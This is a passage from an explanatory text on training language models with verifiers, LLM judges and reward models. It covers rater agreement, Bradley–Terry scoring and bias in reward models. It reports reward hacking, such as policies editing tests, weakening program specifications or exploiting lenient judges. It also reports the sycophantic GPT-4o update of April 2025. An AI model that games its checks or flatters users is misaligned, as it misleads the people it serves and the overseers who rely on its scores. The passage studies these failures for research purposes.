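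The small judge thus did more harm than randomly inverting the verdicts on 40% of groups, even though it accepted more than 90% of correct outputs. These were single runs, and we can't tell from them which errors the policy exploited. The results still show that a good enough judge can come close to an exact verifier, at least when it has to answer a precise question.

### Drift and cost

A judge's error rates also change as the policy changes. Developers usually measure a judge on a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, and training favours those the judge overrates. When Egashira and colleagues trained a policy with a verifier that accepted near misses, the verifier's false positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps.

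Even without such selection, stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which an LLM judge without an answer key caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If this also happens during training, a judge that starts out adequate could become useless as the policy improves. Nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. An answer key doesn't have this problem, because a wrong number won't match it however persuasive the working is.

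Exact verifiers also need less computation than LLM judges. A judge has to read every rollout and may write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and it would have had to do this more than five million times to train R1-Zero. Developers can reduce the computation by using the judge only where a rule fails. In the experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, this added 6% to the time per step with a very small judge and 26% to total training time with another design. Computation is therefore a smaller obstacle than repeatable errors for short answers, but a larger one for long documents, which take a judge much longer to read.

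### What tests and proof checkers miss

An exact verifier is almost always right about whether an output meets its criterion, but that criterion may not be what the developer cares about. Test suites, for example, leave out many inputs. Researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a popular set of short programming exercises, 80-fold, and models' measured success rates fell by up to 29%. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports, and for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from it, an automated search found a fix that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

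Such gaps do not always spoil training. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which incomplete tests inflated the training score by 8 points but did not change accuracy on other problems. The false positives did not grow over 800 steps, probably because each gap was specific to one exercise, so the policy could not learn a trick that worked generally. The danger is greater if the policy can edit the tests, since the same edit may work on every task.

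A program verifier closes the gap in coverage by trying to prove that a program meets its *specification* for every possible input. The specification is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee, and it can be wrong or incomplete. For example, if it only requires a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Proof checkers for mathematics have the same limit. An audit of five collections of problems in the proof language Lean produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove.

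*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a policy against a program verifier. The policy can cheat by weakening the specification, excluding difficult inputs or inserting an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. The researchers therefore added an audit that compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for unproved assumptions. If the policy doesn't cheat, a complete proof scores between 2 and 3 and a partial one between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the policy altered the specification scores between −1 and 0, and one in which the policy assumed what it should have proved scores −2 or less.

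Ma and colleagues also gave credit for partial proofs, so that a group of failed attempts could still produce an update. They scored each attempt by the weighted share of the required proof steps it completed, and fixed the list of steps in advance so that a policy could not raise its share by attempting less. On a benchmark of programs in the language Dafny, the share of held-out tasks with a verified solution rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. Training with a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings reached only 71.0%. Even with an exact verifier, a developer may have to build a good deal around it before it works well as a reward.

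### Gains from meaningless rewards

The J calculation implies that a reward unrelated to correctness should not improve a model's accuracy. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found an apparent exception when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

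The effect depended heavily on the model. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment, random rewards again helped the Qwen model but had little effect on a Llama model or even made it worse. A random reward doesn't indicate which answers are correct, so the Qwen model's gains must have come from something it already had.

Researchers disagree about how training brings it out. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits the change in a token's probability to a fixed percentage of its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Training could therefore strengthen habits that are already common, which improves accuracy if those habits are good. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds the clipping effect too small to explain the gains and attributes them to the strength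 of the starting model.

Another explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama. On a new benchmark that could not have been in either model's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Part of the improvement may also be a measurement artifact. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the standard chat format sharply lowered the Qwen model's score before training, so the baseline was probably too low.

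But memorization can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used two snapshots of the openly documented model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved to more specialized material. Both snapshots learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards. When the earlier snapshot had written the attempts, none of its runs finished above 9.5%. The later snapshot started at 13.5%, and its best run on those attempts reached 80%.

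Random rewards usually help less than they did in that best run. The later snapshot gained an average of 4.5 points over those 16 runs, or 13.7 when it learned from its own attempts, and picking out the best run requires a test with correct answers. Random rewards change a model in arbitrary ways, and if the model already has enough unused skill, the change sometimes improves it. The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, one run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%.

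A rise in accuracy under a new reward therefore does not prove that the model learned anything from the reward. This matters for the evidence on faulty verifiers because, of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A developer can check whether the reward made the difference by repeating the training with random rewards and with a different family of models. Rad and colleagues' run with a J of zero is effectively such a check, and it gained only 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 with correct verdicts.

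## Choose whose judgment the reward should copy

Before collecting any data, a developer has to decide whose judgment the reward model should copy. A verifier for sums makes an error when it accepts a wrong answer, but advice and stories have no correct answer to check against. A reward model's errors can therefore only be measured by comparing its scores with somebody's judgment.

### Four targets

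A reward can target what a user approves of immediately, what proves useful to the user later, what experts rate highly, or what one particular person likes. These targets are easy to confuse because they often favour the same answer.

Suppose a woman who wants to open a café asks a model for feedback on her business plan. Her fixed costs are €18,000 a month, each customer brings in €3 after ingredients, and she expects 80 customers a day. Answer A calls the concept distinctive and polishes her pitch. Answer B points out that she needs 200 customers a day to break even and suggests running a market stall before she signs a lease.

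| Target | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | A | It is pleasant to read, and she has a better pitch the same evening |
| Later usefulness | Probably B | It could save her from losing €10,800 a month |
| Expert rating | B | Experienced lenders look for the break-even point |
| One person's taste | A | Her mentor thinks founders learn more from pitching than from spreadsheets |

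Expert ratings can also differ from later usefulness. If an office block opens next door and fills the café, A would have served her better, even though B was the better advice given what anyone knew at the time. B also wouldn't help her if it were so blunt that she ignored it.

Later usefulness is probably what most people mean by "useful", and it is the hardest of the four to record. The evidence arrives months later, outcomes depend partly on luck, and few users report back. OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which is easy to count, but people may also return to a product because it flatters them.

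### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

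Before the release, the standard evaluations looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a weak safeguard because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. A policy that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, even if its advice is bad. The expert testers judged by a different standard, and they were the ones who noticed a problem.

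The newsletter Interconnects argued that sycophancy probably comes from having the same person write the prompt and rate the answer. Unlike a stranger rating the same two answers, the café owner has a stake in hearing that her plan is good.

### How developers collect comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to prompts that came mainly from OpenAI's customers. They chose the contractors using a screening test for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. Rating answers to someone else's prompt removes the motive to reward flattery, but the rater has to guess what the customer wanted and may guess wrong.

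Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who reads and ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons.

The instructions given to contractors shape what the policy learns. The contractors prioritized helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues also instructed them to reward humility about uncertain matters, and suspect that this is why the finished model hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

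Raters also agree more on some questions than on others. In *RMB* (2024), student raters agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was less harmful. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of raters agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 84% of the time, but their agreement score was 72% when they chose the better of two answers. Part of the gap in the second study may be chance, because if nearly every answer is acceptable, raters who say yes to almost everything will usually agree.

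Developers usually ask for comparisons because people use scales differently. A strict reader may give two stories a 3 and a 5 where a generous one gives them a 6 and an 8, yet both prefer the second story. Separate scores can also be very noisy. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three people scored each of 100 creative responses. Their agreement was 0.23 for craft and 0.04 for originality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Averaging helped, since the mean human scores still correlated with an automated judge's scores at 0.62 for craft and 0.44 for originality. However, comparisons don't record whether the better answer was slightly or much better, or whether both were bad.

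Asking several people about the same pair also reduces noise. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the most common answer among three raters matched the researchers' answer 77% of the time. Using three raters takes three times as many judgments per pair, and the extra judgments could instead cover new prompts.

### How often raters agree

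Raw agreement is hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often report *kappa*, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people choosing at random between two answers agree half the time, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.23 ÷ 0.5, or 0.46.

For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared the two research reports in each of 5,651 pairs. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response to a health question met a given criterion. The table lists figures from both studies alongside the 2022 figures and those for fiction.

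| Judgment | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer to an instruction (Ouyang and colleagues) | 73% among the trained raters, 77% in a separate group | About 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Better research report (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*) | 71% | 0.43 |
| Better story (Motwani and colleagues) | 77% to 85%, depending on the two raters | Moderate |
| Health response meets a criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas) | About 78% | Just under 0.4 |

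After correcting for chance, physicians agree with each other no more than judges of fiction do, which is surprising if one thinks of medicine as factual and fiction as a matter of taste. The physicians' raw agreement looks high mainly because they passed 77% of responses. Two physicians passing responses at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

Little of the physicians' disagreement came from some being stricter than others. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the individual case. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Better-written cases could therefore reduce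 disagreement, but only a little, because missing information explained only about 3% of it.

Splitting a judgment into narrower questions doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from many fields. When experts gave 48 stories a pass or fail on separate qualities such as pacing and coherence, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.27 to 0.39. Experts deciding whether a narrator was unreliable reached 0.72. Reviewers of scientific manuscripts averaged 0.17 across 48 studies.

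### What disagreement means for a reward model

The usual measure of a reward model is how often it gives the higher score to the rater's choice from a pair. Disagreement between raters limits this accuracy, but the limit can be higher than the rate at which raters agree with each other.

Suppose a share *m* of raters prefer the more popular answer in a pair. A model that always picks the popular answer matches a randomly chosen rater with probability *m*. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)², which is lower than *m* unless the raters as a group are unanimous or evenly split. If *m* is the same for every pair, 73% agreement implies an *m* of about 84%, so the best possible model would score about 84%. If raters are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible model would also score only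 73%. The highest achievable score therefore lies between 73% and about 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound, close to the 65.7% its own model reached. By the same calculation, the ceiling could be as high as 83%, so the model may have had more room to improve. A model can also exceed the human figure, as one did on the physicians' data. On a score that gives equal weight to passes and fails, a Gemma model in *MeditronFO* (2026) predicted individual physicians' verdicts at 0.698, while the physicians predicted one another's at 0.672.

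Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model learns habits peculiar to its raters. They divided the raters into five groups and trained on four at a time. The model's accuracy was 72.4% on raters in the training groups and 69.6% on the group left out. Most of what it learned was therefore common to the raters, who had all passed the same screening and followed the same instructions.

A reward model can accurately predict its raters' choices even when their judgment is poor. Random disagreements between raters partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, as random verifier errors do. A preference that all the raters share, such as a liking for confident prose, doesn't cancel out, and learning it makes the model better at predicting their choices.

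### Expert and lay readers

For writing, the choice of raters can reverse the result. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Then 28 people from graduate creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

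| AI passage preferred for writing quality | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI given instructions and examples | About 27% | About 57% |
| AI also trained on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

The top row converts the study's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82 into shares. A developer who collected votes from general readers would have concluded that the AI already wrote better than the trained writers, but the experts preferred the trained writers nearly three times out of four. The experts disliked AI passages more when detection software could recognize them as AI-written, and clichés accounted for part of this difference.

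The trained writers also agreed with one another much more, with a kappa for writing quality of 0.41 in the first comparison, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. One general reader's vote is therefore a poor predictor of another's, but on average the general readers had a clear preference that a reward model could learn.

Loyalty alone can't explain the first result. The experts had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own, but they came to prefer the AI once it had trained on an author's books. Their agreement on quality also rose, to 0.67. The evidence suggests that trained readers notice faults that others overlook, but it doesn't show whether prose without those faults would serve a general audience better.

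### Where story preferences come from

Expert comparisons are expensive, so the largest collections for fiction use data from readers' online activity. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains 43,827 training pairs built from a Reddit forum where users write stories to a shared prompt and others vote on them. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as better.

Raw vote counts are misleading because earlier stories have more time to collect votes and long stories tend to win. Fein and colleagues therefore removed stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar counts. They kept a pair only if the winner was posted later, and balanced the set so that the longer story won half the time. These rules mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule reached only 65% accuracy on the test pairs. The best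 model trained on the filtered pairs reached 78%, compared with 73% for the best LLM judge without special training.

The labels reflect the tastes of a forum whose users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. The winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline. On new AI-written stories, 46 paid readers preferred the story the reward model scored highest over the one it scored lowest by 57% to 41%, so the forum's taste only weakly predicted other people's.

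Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, assembled about 100,000 pairs of stories, of which only about 6,000 are based on readers' behaviour. In those, they counted the story that more people read on the Chinese site Douban as the better one, though a story can attract readers without pleasing them. Another 30,000 pairs set a human story against a version that a language model deliberately made worse, for example by spoiling the ending. About 10,000 more compare two AI continuations, only one of which drew on the human author's text. Xia and colleagues assumed that the original human story and the continuation that drew on the author's text were better, and checked each assumption on only 20 samples. In the remaining pairs, more than half the total, AI models chose between two AI stories.

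Their reward model chose the best of four stories 75.0% of the time on their benchmark, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, the best existing model they tested. Language models proposed many of the benchmark's rankings and people then verified them, so the result is not an independent test of human taste.

### Is taste shared or individual?

Pooling thousands of votes makes sense if people are judging the same quality with some error. If they like different things, the average may match nobody's taste. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume accepted that beauty is a matter of feeling but denied that everyone's feelings are equally good guides. His standard was the joint verdict of judges with good sense, fine perception, practice, broad experience and no prejudice. He illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste a cask of wine,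 and one detects leather and the other iron. The others laugh at both until someone empties the cask and finds a key on a leather strap.

The trained writers' higher agreement fits Hume's view. Fein and colleagues add that expert writers have agreed well when ranking poetry and prose, and that creative writing programmes assign much the same books. But those shared reading lists could also explain the agreement, and with prose there is rarely independent evidence that the experts detected something real. Even Hume allowed for blameless differences in individual taste, such as a preference for different poets at different ages.

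*TIGER* (Gu, Lin et al., 2026) tested how much individual taste adds in choosing research ideas. It trained a separate reward model for each person, whereas other projects use citations as a record of a whole community's judgment. Five language models each proposed one idea for each of 400 real research requests. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to +2, and three AI models scored them too. Each rater's reward model was trained on 320 requests and tested on ordering pairs of ideas from the other 80.

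| Whose ratings to predict | Model of PhD 1 | Model of PhD 2 | Models of the three AI raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54% to 67% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 46% to 62% |

Each researcher's own model predicted their judgments best, but it beat the other researcher's model by only 1.9 points in one case and 5.4 in the other. These gaps may be slightly too large, because Gu and colleagues chose the final version of each model by its accuracy on the same 80 requests. So most of what the models could learn about the two researchers' taste was common to both. Models of the AI raters predicted the researchers' judgments much less well, but they also received different input, which may explain part of the gap.

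Gu and colleagues then used GRPO to train a small policy for each rater. The reward was the rater's predicted taste, minus penalties from a separate LLM judge for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work or proposing an infeasible study. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it, so that persuasive wording would not raise the score.

The first researcher preferred the resulting policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the second in 17 of 30. Chance alone would produce at least 19 about one time in ten, and at least 17 nearly three times in ten. Even a clear preference over GPT-4.1 would not show that the ideas suited one researcher in particular. Testing that would require each researcher to compare their own policy with the other's. Only the AI raters made such comparisons, and they preferred their own policies in 63% to 97%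 of cases.

Another result suggests that general quality mattered more than personal taste. When the AI model GPT-5.6 Terra was the rater, the full system won 67% of comparisons against a version trained without Terra's taste. It won 91% against a version trained without the LLM judge's quality penalties, which were the same for every rater.

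## Fit a reward model to comparisons

Raters can compare only a limited number of answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every new rollout. A reward model fitted to the raters' comparisons supplies those scores.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another multiply. If raters prefer draft A of a condolence letter to draft B by 2 to 1, and B to draft C by 3 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1.

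Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Pick any draft as a reference, and let the score *r* of every other draft be the logarithm of its odds of beating that reference. The log odds between any two drafts are then the difference between their scores:

log( P(A beats B) ÷ P(B beats A) ) = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so solving for the first gives

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

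The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. At a gap of 1, the predicted share of raters who prefer A is 73%, and at a gap of 2 it is 88%.

In training, the reward model scores both answers in a pair. If *d* is the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the one the rater rejected, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice:

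loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + e^−*d*)

The gradient of the loss is −(1 − P) for the chosen answer's score and +(1 − P) for the rejected answer's score. The optimizer therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's. Both gradients have size 1 − P, which is the probability the model gave to the rejected answer being preferred.

| Score gap *d* | Predicted share who prefer the chosen answer | Strength of the push |
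|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.12 |

If 73 out of 100 raters prefer A, the gap between the two scores settles at about 1, because 73 comparisons then push it up with a strength of 0.27 each and 27 push it down with a strength of 0.73 each, which cancels out. If all 100 prefer A, nothing pushes the gap down, so it keeps growing until training ends. A large gap may therefore show that raters agree on A, even if each of them prefers it only slightly.

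The comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between those scores the same, so the predictions don't change. A condolence letter that scores 3 therefore isn't necessarily better than feedback on a business plan that scores 1. GRPO avoids this problem because it subtracts the average score of the attempts at the same prompt. But a developer who wants to discard all answers below some fixed score needs a further assumption. For example, they could choose a reference answer to each prompt, assume that these reference answers are all equally good, and score other answers relative to the one for their prompt.

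A single score also can't represent every pattern of preference. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can match all three preferences. And if half the readers want blunt feedback and half want gentle feedback, both kinds get middling scores. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single output with a small network that produces a different score each time it runs. The scores from many runs form a distribution, which had more separate peaks when human raters disagreed more. For reinforcement learning, however, the paper averaged these scores into one number.

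### A current open model

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight openly available reward models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each starts as a language model that already follows instructions, whose last layer computes the probability of each possible next token. A new layer replaces that layer and computes one number from the network's internal state at the end of the answer. Liu and colleagues used this standard design with the plain Bradley–Terry loss and focused on the data.

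Skywork-Reward-V2 collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, annotators checked the labels of a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. Several language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and looked for new pairs resembling those where it was wrong or unsure. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs.

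The second stage involved no people. A pair could stay if the current reward model agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, language models judged it again. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, was another filter.

Filtering the pairs mattered more than adding more of them. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the starting model. About 290,000 filtered pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

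How the annotators worked also made a large difference. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the benchmark average by 0.4 points from 71.0. Giving annotators notes on what a good answer to that prompt required increased the gain to 1.1 points, and giving them search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. The best labels therefore recorded what people concluded after checking facts and running code. This helps with factual answers, but annotators can't use a search engine to find out which of two stories is more moving.

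### Length and formatting

Reward models tend to score long or heavily formatted answers higher. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this by pairing better and worse answers and varying their styles. The better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in hard pairs. A model whose scores didn't depend on style would do equally well on all three.

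| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9B, trained on an earlier Skywork dataset | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, built on Qwen3 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, built on Llama 3.1 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The Gemma model, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) used as a baseline, did worse than chance on the hard pairs. The larger dataset helped a great deal, but the underlying language model evidently matters too, because the two Skywork models in the table are the same size and trained on the same data, yet differ by 16 points on the hard pairs.

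Part of the bias comes from the raters. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the longer answer wins more often than not in preference datasets, so length helps predict what raters chose. A few bad labels can also have a large effect. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting to the training data, and labelled the formatted answer as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7% of the data and pairs with lists 1.4%. The resulting model scored bold text higher 89.0% of the time and lists higher 92.5%. A likely reason is that everything the two answers share cancels out in the difference between their scores, so the optimizer can reduce the loss on such a pair only by rewarding the formatting.

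Developers can try to correct biases in the data, during training or in the finished scores. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects them in the finished scores, and measures them by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. The formatting study's correction, applied during training, brought the preference for bold text and lists close to the ideal 50%. Filtering the formatted pairs out of the data worked less well and substantially lowered accuracy on a general benchmark.

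Corrections can also fail on new data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between an answer's length and its score for three reward models on a general benchmark. Part of this correlation may reflect quality, since a longer answer can be more complete. A correction fitted on other data left two of the correlations about the same and raised the third from 0.37 to 0.44.

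Corrections for length shouldn't remove its effect altogether, because a recipe is worse without its steps. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. It also warns that correcting one bias can lead the policy to exploit another, such as a bias toward flattery.

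A test of a correction therefore needs both kinds of prompt. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test set of real human choices in which people preferred the shorter of two answers, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. This test set can detect a bias towards length, but a model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

### Reward models that give reasons

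General-purpose reward models do badly on fiction. When Xia and colleagues asked models to pick the best of four stories, two earlier Skywork models chose correctly 31% and 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Several other reward models did worse than guessing. Models also did worse when a human wrote the best story and language models wrote the others, so a policy trained on their scores might move further from human writing.

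One possible remedy is a reward model that writes an analysis before it gives a verdict. A standard reward model has to compute its score in a single pass through the network, whereas a model that writes can compare plot and characters separately and refer back to what it has written. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, built at Alibaba. The model reads the characters, the earlier plot, an outline of what should happen next, and two possible continuations. It discusses qualities such as coherence and originality, then names the better continuation.

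Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of continuations without explaining their choices. Li and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis and a verdict for each pair, once with the continuations in each order. They kept about 1,400 pairs for which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's, and trained their model to imitate the analyses.

Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model further on the remaining pairs, along with new pairs on which several language models gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. For each pair, the model wrote several analyses, and each earned +1 if its verdict matched the label and −1 if it did not. Training a judge of fiction became a verifiable task because the label served as an answer key. The reward did not depend on whether the analysis was sensible or related to the verdict. They also gave extra weight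 to confident mistakes and hesitant correct verdicts, and less to confident correct ones.

| Judge, on 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Standard reward model, 32B | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| Model that gives reasons, after imitation only, 32B | 63.1% |
| Model that gives reasons, after GRPO, 32B | 68.3% |

Li and colleagues also trained a 72-billion-parameter policy with each reward model, keeping the rest of the method the same. People preferred stories from the policy trained with the reasoning model 62.7% of the time. The benefit must have come from better verdicts, because the policy received only +1 or −1 for each story. Li and colleagues instead credit the richer feedback that written analysis provides, but the policy never received that analysis.

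The standard reward model was also a weak baseline, since its 54.1% accuracy on 500 test pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing. Xia and colleagues' story model, trained on about 100,000 pairs, also outputs only a score, and its 75.0% accuracy in choosing among four stories suggests that a model can judge stories fairly well without writing out reasons. Writing out reasons may mainly help when there are few expert labels, because the model can draw on what it has already learned about fiction.

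Reasoning helps a judge more reliably when the judge can work out the right answer. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers to hard questions, with only one correct answer in each pair. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini judged 74.8% of the pairs correctly at its low reasoning setting and 86.2% at its high setting, compared with 80.0% for the main 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. o3-mini did better on reasoning and coding questions, but the Skywork model scored 76.6% to o3-mini's 67.5% on knowledge questions, where further thought can't supply missing facts.

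### Compare every pair of drafts

GRPO needs a score for each answer, which a judge that compares two answers doesn't directly provide. Li and colleagues chose one answer in each group at random as a reference, and gave each of the others +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This takes only one comparison for each remaining answer, but the scores are crude. If the reference happens to be the best answer, all the others get −1.

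A more thorough method is to compare every rollout with every other and use its win rate as the reward. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes this method as a baseline and traces the idea to an earlier system called ArenaRL. Four drafts of the condolence letter require 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 comparisons, which might come out as follows:

| Draft | Beats | Win rate | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1 | +1.34 |
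| B | C, D | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | D | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0 | −1.34 |

The mean win rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.373, so draft A's advantage is 0.5 ÷ 0.373, or 1.34.

This method needs no separate reward model, and it works even when preferences are circular. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats A and all three beat D, then A, B and C each have a win rate of 2/3 and an advantage of +0.58, while D gets −1.73. But the average win rate is always one half, so the reward can't show whether the drafts are improving from one step to the next. And if the judge has to name a winner in every comparison, four almost equally good drafts can get the same spread of advantages as four very different ones.

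The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from 28 for eight drafts to 120 for sixteen. With R1-Zero's settings of 32 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, each training step would take 3,840 comparisons, whereas a standard reward model would compute 512 scores.

Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. Showing each pair in both orders corrects for this but doubles the number of comparisons. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested a shortcut for image generation in which the judge saw each pair in only one order. The image shown first won 62.5% of the time, so the average reward fell from 0.625 for the first rollout in a group to 0.376 for the last. The policy ended 3.84 points behind one trained with both orders. The damage was probably limited because a rollout's place in the group was unrelated to its content, so the policy couldn't exploit the bias.

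### Test the reward model before using it

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it gives the right answer the highest score on a benchmark. In RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, models chose between two answers. Leading models soon passed 90%, and by then the scores were no longer informative. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results in reinforcement learning.

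*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by requiring the reward model to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts came from real conversations that no earlier benchmark had included. Its six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic and ties. Tie questions have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, with only small differences among the correct ones.

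*Skill-RM* (2026) lists recent scores on this and two other benchmarks:

| Reward model | Output | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
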